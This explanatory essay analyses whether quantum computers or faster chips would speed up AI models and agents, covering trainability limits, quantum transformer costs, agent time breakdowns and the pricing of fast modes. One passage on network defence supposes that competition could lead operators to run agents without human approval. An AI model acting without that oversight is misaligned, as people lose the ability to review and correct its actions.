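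Training gets much harder as circuits grow. In many designs, changing an angle hardly affects the error, so the ordinary computer can't work out which way to turn it. Researchers call this a barren plateau because a graph of the error against the angles is almost flat. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, trace it to the enormous space in which the circuit works. The error depends on the overlap between the circuit's state and the property it measures. Two random directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so this overlap is usually close to zero.

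If the typical effect of an angle shrinks in proportion to 1/√(2ⁿ) for n qubits, detecting it takes about 2ⁿ runs, because an effect of size δ takes about 1/δ² runs to detect. At a microsecond per run, a single angle would take about a million runs, or one second, with 20 qubits and about 10^15 runs, or 36 years, with 50 qubits.

Some circuits avoid barren plateaus, such as shallow circuits in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours and the computer measures one qubit at a time. In a row of 1,000 qubits with five layers of gates, each measurement depends on at most ten qubits, so the effect of an angle doesn't shrink as the row gets longer. But ten qubits have only 1,024 amplitudes, which a laptop can easily track.

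Cerezo and colleagues argue that this is a general pattern. Designers avoid the plateau by confining the relevant part of the calculation to a small region of the huge space, which an ordinary computer can usually simulate. Every widely used method they examined fits the pattern, although some simulations need initial measurements from a quantum computer before an ordinary computer can do the rest.

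They don't claim a proof for all circuits, and they describe one contrived exception. *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models* (2024) constructs more exceptions by planting a problem that only a quantum computer can solve inside a trainable circuit. It concedes that all natural-looking models so far are either trainable or hard to copy on an ordinary computer, but not both.

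*Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (November 2026) points out that knowing a small subspace exists isn't enough to simulate a circuit, because the ordinary computer also has to find the subspace and describe the circuit's effect on it efficiently. The paper doesn't claim a quantum advantage, since the structures that prevent plateaus often do allow simulation. Cerezo and colleagues also allow that good starting angles might put a circuit on a slope in an otherwise flat landscape, and that tests on larger machines might bring surprises.

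Trainable quantum circuits could in principle replace parts of a language model. *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) describes replacing transformer blocks with small quantum modules in a model with 30 billion weights. This would almost certainly slow down the model on current hardware. If a 48-layer model produces 50 tokens a second, each layer takes about 0.4 milliseconds. Measuring one output of a quantum module to within 1% takes about 10,000 runs. Proctor and colleagues measured 310,000 operations a second on IBM Boston. At that speed, with ten operations per run, the runs for one layer would take about a third of a second. A quantum module might improve the model's answers or reduce the number of weights it needs, but neither would make it produce tokens faster.

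### Quantum transformers

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures*, carry out the steps of a Transformer on the amplitudes of a quantum state. They assume that the model is already trained and that the computer can use each weight matrix through a block encoding, a quantum operation whose own matrix contains the weight matrix in one corner. From these operations they build the attention block, the normalization steps and the feedforward block. The result is a state whose amplitudes are the layer's output for one token.

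For a text of N tokens and a model of width d, one layer needs an estimated d^1.5 × √N uses of the block encodings, compared with Nd + d² steps on an ordinary computer. For long texts, the second number is about √(N/d) times the first, so the quantum advantage grows with the length of the text. The table applies these formulas to a layer as wide as those of Llama 3 70B (d = 8,192), on the assumption that each use takes only 170 microseconds, the time for a single Toffoli gate.

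| Length of text | Ordinary steps | Quantum uses | Ratio | Quantum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 134 million | 67 million | 2 | 3.2 hours |
| 1 million tokens | 8.3 billion | 740 million | 11 | 35 hours |
| 1 billion tokens | 8.2 trillion | 23 billion | 350 | 46 days |

An H100 at full capacity could do the 8.2 trillion steps in the last row in about 8 milliseconds, not counting memory delays. The text would have to be about 10^26 tokens long for the quantum computer to be as fast. The formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors, but using a block encoding of a large matrix takes many gates, so the times in the table are probably far too short. Guo and colleagues don't claim a proven advantage for the whole process.

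Real language models also have dozens of layers. One way to connect them is to measure each layer's output and load the numbers again for the next. The formula that Guo and colleagues use gives about 90,000 runs to read 8,192 numbers to within 1%, and the next layer needs the outputs for every token in the text. Another way is to leave the numbers in the amplitudes between layers, but Guo and colleagues warn that simply connecting layers like this makes the amount of computation grow exponentially with the number of layers.

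Rattew, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers*, showed how to keep everything in the amplitudes for an image-recognition network with several layers. Their gain depends on what is in QRAM:

- With both the input and the weights in QRAM, the cost for a fixed number of layers grows only with powers of the logarithm of the input's size.
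- With only the weights in QRAM, they get a quartic speedup over an exact ordinary calculation for shallow networks.
- With no QRAM, they get a quadratic speedup for a similar network without the large final layer.

The quartic speedup comes from a network designed to have an enormous final layer. The network expands an input of N numbers to N² numbers, which the final layer multiplies by an N²-by-N² matrix. That matrix has N⁴ weights, or a trillion for an input of 1,000 numbers. An ordinary computer has to go through all of them, while the quantum computer's work grows roughly in proportion to N. This would be impressive if somebody could build a passive QRAM with a trillion entries and if such a layer were useful.

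The number of layers is the bigger problem for language models. Quantum operations are linear, so to apply a nonlinear function to a list of numbers, the computer has to build an operation that depends on those numbers. This takes several copies of the list, and producing each copy means running all the earlier layers again. In the formula that Rattew and colleagues derive, each layer therefore multiplies the amount of computation by about (log(√N/ε))². With a million inputs (N) and an error (ε) of 1%, this factor is about 276. Two layers multiply the computation by 76,000, ten layers by about 10^24, and the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B by about 10^195.

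Rattew and colleagues suspect that this is unavoidable in general. They suggest using quantum computers for wide, shallow networks, or measuring after every few layers to reset the amount of computation needed. They also mention a less accurate technique that might allow up to about 25 layers. None of these results speeds up token generation for an existing model with billions of weights. Even a much better quantum transformer would have to produce tokens one after another.

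### Learning tasks with a proven advantage

Some of the strongest results avoid the loading problem by starting with quantum data. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues studied experiments that produce copies of an unknown quantum state. The usual method measures each copy separately, and measuring one property disturbs others. A quantum computer can store two copies and measure them together, which reveals something about many properties at once. They proved that some tasks then need exponentially fewer experiments, and demonstrated a large advantage with 40 superconducting qubits. This could save a lot of laboratory time, but only when the data arrive as quantum states, which text and photographs do not.

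Google researchers extended the idea to generative models, which learn to produce new examples. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025) defines an advantage as learning to generate the desired outputs substantially better than any ordinary computer can. The outputs can be ordinary data, quantum states or quantum circuits. The team used a 68-qubit processor and designed its models to be trainable but hard to simulate, so they may be an exception to the pattern that Cerezo and colleagues describe. But the models learned patterns that quantum circuits had produced. Nobody has shown that human language contains patterns of this kind, so there is little reason to expect these models to generate text faster or better.

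Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (April 2026) proved in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that a small quantum computer can sort ordinary data into categories and find the main pattern in a dataset with exponentially less memory than an ordinary computer would need. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard.

Quantum oracle sketching uses each piece of data once and then discards it. For example, entries from a list of a million yes-or-no values might arrive in random order, with repeats. Each time a "yes" arrives, the computer turns the phase of that entry's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. After 100 million arrivals, each entry has come up about 100 times, so the phase of each "yes" entry has turned by about 180 degrees, which flips the amplitude's sign. The test circuit in Grover's search performs the same sign flip. The computer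 never stores the list and needs only about 20 qubits to identify the entries, plus some working space.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory savings for film reviews and for measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Their simulations suggest that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers, depending on which ordinary method is used for comparison.

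Saving memory doesn't usually save time. If an algorithm consults the million-entry list ten times, the computer has to repeat the process each time. Each repetition also has to be ten times as accurate to keep the total error the same, which takes ten times as many arrivals. The algorithm therefore needs ten billion arrivals, which take about 20 days at 170 microseconds each. An ordinary computer could store the same list in 125 kilobytes. For a list of a trillion entries, which takes up 125 gigabytes, the quantum computer would need about 54,000 years. Many of the steps can run in parallel, which might shorten this a lot, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice.

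The quantum computer would be faster when the data keep changing and are too large to store, as they might be in a large physics experiment. An ordinary computer with too little memory would then need vastly more data to reach the same answer. This speedup applies to certain kinds of data analysis, and Zhao and colleagues don't show that it extends to training or running a large language model.

### Simulations as training data

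Quantum computers could also help AI by supplying it with data. Zhao and colleagues count simulating quantum systems among the few established uses with a convincing advantage from start to finish. The input is a short description of a molecule, so loading it takes little time, and a chemist often needs just one number, such as the molecule's energy.

Chemists already train neural networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces between atoms. The training examples come mostly from approximate calculations on ordinary computers, so the networks also learn the errors in those calculations. The approximations are least reliable where many electrons strongly affect one another, as in FeMoco. A quantum computer could calculate more accurate examples for such cases. A network trained on them could then estimate the energy of a similar molecule in a fraction of a second, without a quantum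 computer.

The examples would be slow to compute at first. One FeMoco energy takes about two days on a superconducting machine at the estimated gate speed, so 10,000 of them would take one machine 55 years. Smaller molecules need fewer gates, and researchers can train a network mainly on approximate data, which is faster to compute, then correct it with a few accurate examples. Whether a few hundred accurate examples are enough depends on how much the molecules have in common.

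If this works, it could shorten the search for catalysts, battery materials or drugs, because researchers could rule out bad candidates before making them in a laboratory. The AI would answer chemistry questions better but no faster. Its training time and tokens per second would still depend on the ordinary chips that run it.

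## How much faster hardware speeds up finished work

When new hardware makes a language model write faster, the user saves at most the time the writing used to take. In May 2026 Artificial Analysis timed Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI's trillion-weight open model, on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the model ran at 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times as fast as on the next-fastest GPU cloud. For a coding request with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, Cerebras delivered the complete response in 5.6 seconds. Moonshot's official service took 163.7 seconds, 29 times as long.

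The two ratios differ mainly because they have different baselines. Moonshot's own service was much slower than the best GPU clouds. In the test of complete responses, Cerebras was just over six times as fast as its closest rival, the cloud company Clarifai, a ratio close to the 6.7 for token speed.

The ratios also cover different stages of the work. Tokens per second measures only how fast the model writes, while the 5.6 seconds also include reading the prompt and reasoning before the answer. At 981 tokens a second, the answer takes about half a second, so the earlier stages took about five seconds. The model probably spent much of that time writing out its reasoning, which would explain why the whole response sped up about as much as the token rate.

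Cerebras has also timed longer jobs. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long, although Sol generated tokens 11 times as fast. The models are different, and one may write more reasoning per question than the other.

Cerebras's other test is more informative because it ran Sol at both speeds. On GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional knowledge work, Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as Standard. If Ultrafast generated tokens 14 times as fast, the maximum OpenAI gives, then by Amdahl's law about 88% of the Standard time went to generating tokens and 12% to everything else. Even if generating tokens took no time, the work would finish only 8.7 times as fast as Standard.

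### A one-hour task for an agent

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the output and decides what to do next. Suppose an agent takes 60 minutes to fix a fault in a program. It spends 30 minutes generating text, 20 running tests and other tools, and 10 waiting for people to answer questions or approve changes. With a model a thousand times faster, the task takes:

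30/1,000 + 20 + 10 ≈ 30 minutes

A model 14 times faster would finish in about 32 minutes, and one a thousand times faster would save only two more minutes. If a programmer would need eight hours for the same repair, the thousandfold speedup would widen the speed gap on this task from 8 times to 16 times.

The result depends heavily on what else changes.

| Task with a model 1,000 times faster | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
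|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 |
| Tools also run 10 times faster | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 |
| Tools run 10 times faster and nobody has to approve anything | 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 |
| Pure reasoning, with no tools or people | 60 minutes | 3.6 seconds | 1,000 |

Tools can often run faster without new kinds of hardware. Many tests don't depend on one another, so a company can run them on several computers at once. *Executing as You Generate* (2026) describes another method, which starts running a program while the model is still writing it. Some of the tool time then overlaps with the writing time, but this helps less as models get faster. If the model writes for only two seconds, the overlap can save at most two seconds.

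Mathematics comes closest to pure reasoning, because a proof needs no laboratory and may need few tools. But if people have to check the proof, checking soon becomes the slowest step. Someone who reads 238 words a minute needs 42 minutes to read a 10,000-word proof, and longer to understand it.

### Where agents spend their time

Real coding agents divide their time roughly as in the example. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers' daily work with Claude Code and Codex. The average request took 4.3 minutes, of which the model took 41% and tools took 60% (the two overlap slightly). If the model were instant, the average request would finish about 1.7 times as fast.

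Requests varied widely around this average. Half of them involved 0.3 seconds or less of tool time, so a faster model would speed up nearly all of the work in those requests. The 4% of tool calls that lasted over a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time.

The model's share of the time also includes the wait before it starts writing, which Zhu and colleagues estimate at 3.1 seconds per step for Codex. A typical step then produces 184 tokens at about 61 a second, which takes another 3 seconds, so even instant writing would only halve the model's time on that step. According to Anthropic's developer guide, fast mode mainly speeds up output rather than shortening the time to the first token.

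Other measurements vary with the kind of work. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares coding with searching a local collection of documents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) includes the time to start the agent and the isolated environment where it runs its code, which is 31–48% of the total. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) tests several agent programs on different sets of tasks. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) covers agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing the next action. These agents spend most of their time on model calls for planning and reflection, so faster models would help them most.

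| Work | Time outside the model | Speedup with an instant model |
|---|---|---|
| Document search (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*) | at least 62% | at most 1.6 |
| Everyday coding (Zhu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.7 |
| Coding, including start-up (*AgentCgroup*) | 55–60% | 1.7–1.8 |
| Coding benchmarks (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*) | at least 39% | at most 2.6 |
| Several agents (*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*) | at least 13–48% | at most 2.1–7.7 |
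| Operating a computer (*OSWorld-Human*) | 4–24% | 4–25 |

None of these figures includes the time between requests, when the agent waits for its user. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, these gaps made up 92% of the total time, largely because some people left sessions open for hours or days. If each gap is capped at an hour, people still account for 64% of the time and the model for 14.5%, so an instant model would cut the total by about a seventh.

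### What extra speed can buy

Users can have a faster model do more work in the same time instead of waiting less. A model that runs eight times faster can write 80,000 tokens of reasoning in the time it used to take to write 10,000, which may produce a better answer. It can also make eight attempts instead of one. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success and a test can identify a correct answer, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight will succeed.

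*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests that running ten copies of a small, fast model and picking the best result could match a model ten times bigger. The essay warns that the attempts are often redundant, which reduces the gain, and suggests training models to produce more varied attempts.

Independent attempts don't require high serial speed, because eight ordinary copies of the model can work in parallel. Serial speed matters more when each attempt depends on the result of the last one, as when an agent tries a repair, sees a test fail and tries something else. Higher serial speed might also reduce the time lost waiting for people. Gwern suggests that an agent waiting for a reply could plan for each likely answer, then respond as soon as the real one arrives.

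Speed is especially valuable in contests, where a small lead can decide the outcome. Gwern gives several examples:

- A trading program that is a nanosecond faster than its competitors may win most of the trades.
- A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which move its opponent is making and choosing the one that beats it.
- AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, could win partly through superhuman speed and precision in controlling its units.

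In all three, speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. But they depend on fast reactions, and a language model that takes seconds to reason through a problem would be too slow for the first two.

Defending a computer network is a more realistic contest for language models. If two sides face the one-hour task above and only one has the thousandfold faster model, both still need 20 minutes for tools and 10 for people, but the faster side finishes half an hour earlier. It could save another 10 minutes by skipping human approval, so competition may encourage both sides to give up human oversight.

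So far, OpenAI describes a more cautious use. Its engineers use Sol Ultrafast during failures of the company's systems to read logs, find likely causes and help prepare a repair. OpenAI says the engineers remain responsible for judgment and for deploying the repair.

### What limits AI-run research

OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company says Ultrafast now lets them run several rounds in a working day. This requires the experiments to finish within a few hours, which a faster language model doesn't guarantee.

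*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four scientific tasks, including estimating the distance of galaxies from images and predicting how RNA molecules fold. For most of the tasks, the agent had to find a suitable specialist model, prepare the data and write code to run the model on a single GPU. Running code took most of the time, so even an instant language model would have sped up the work by less than a factor of two.

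The agents had 5, 10 or 20 minutes per task. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information about the specialist model or was capable enough to use the time well. Information about what to use and how to use it mattered more than either the time limit or the agent's model size. This suggests that speeding up an agent that lacks crucial information may do little good. There is a stronger case for using faster hardware to make several attempts, because in 42% of the configurations, repeating a run with identical settings changed whether the agent finished at all.

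Faster thinking can save even less time in laboratory work than in these tasks, which need only a computer. Suppose each experiment takes 24 hours, because cells have to grow, and an agent needs one hour to interpret the result and design the next experiment. Twenty rounds take 500 hours, or about 21 days. Instant thinking would save 20 of those hours, or 4%.

The time saved could be much greater if the agent used its speed to think more about each experiment. If better choices reduced the number of rounds from 20 to 10, the project would take half as long. The speedup from faster AI in experimental science therefore depends largely on how many experiments extra reasoning can replace.

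A limited computing budget has a similar effect on AI research. If a team's processors can train one experimental model a day, an agent that proposes a thousand ideas an hour can still test only one a day. Some human decisions also run on a fixed schedule, such as funding approvals by a committee that meets once a month.

### The price of speed

Prices give some idea of what speed is worth to buyers. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the prices of a million output tokens at different speeds on its service for developers.

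| Service | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Batch (results arrive later) | $25 | $20 |
| Standard | $50 | $40 |
| Fast | $100 | $80 |
| Ultrafast | $300 | $120, rising to $240 in March 2027 |

GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode costs six times as much as Standard and runs up to eight times as fast. If the agent in the one-hour example writes 50 tokens a second for 30 minutes, it produces 90,000 tokens, which cost $4.50 at the Standard price. But Zhu and colleagues found that output accounts for only 11% of the cost of using coding agents. Most of the rest goes to rereading the conversation, files and tool results at every step. If output is also 11% of the cost here, the whole task would cost about $40 in Standard mode and $240 in Ultrafast.

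Ultrafast would cut the writing from 30 minutes to just under 4. The buyer would pay $200 more to save about 26 minutes, or roughly $460 per hour. That may be a bargain for a shop whose website is down, but few companies would pay it to finish a routine repair sooner.

Buyers who can wait get much more work for their money. For the price of one Ultrafast attempt with GPT-6 Astra, they can run twelve in batch mode. If each attempt has the same 10% chance of success as before, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the twelve will succeed. For some models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also takes 30% off the Standard price if the customer accepts a two-hour completion window, or 40% off for an eight-hour window.

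OpenAI and Anthropic advise against paying for speed in many cases. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* tells customers to avoid Fast mode for large data-processing jobs, which often don't need it. Anthropic's guide for Claude Code users recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and fast mode for live debugging and other interactive work.

Moderate speedups have become cheaper. The 2.5-fold speedup of Claude that Willison described in February 2026 cost six times the normal price. By August, according to OpenAI, a similar speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol cost only twice the Standard price. If prices keep falling, buyers may start using fast modes for work they now leave to run overnight.

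Very high serial speed is likely to stay expensive on GPUs as long as it leaves most of a chip's capacity unused. Shan and colleagues compare ordinary service to a bus and fast service to a race car that carries one or two people. They argue that most buyers need a fast option within a general-purpose fleet, not a fleet of specialised machines. An operator with GPUs can switch them between fast and cheap service as demand changes. An operator that buys specialised chips risks leaving hardware idle if it buys too many and turning away its highest-paying customers if it buys too few.
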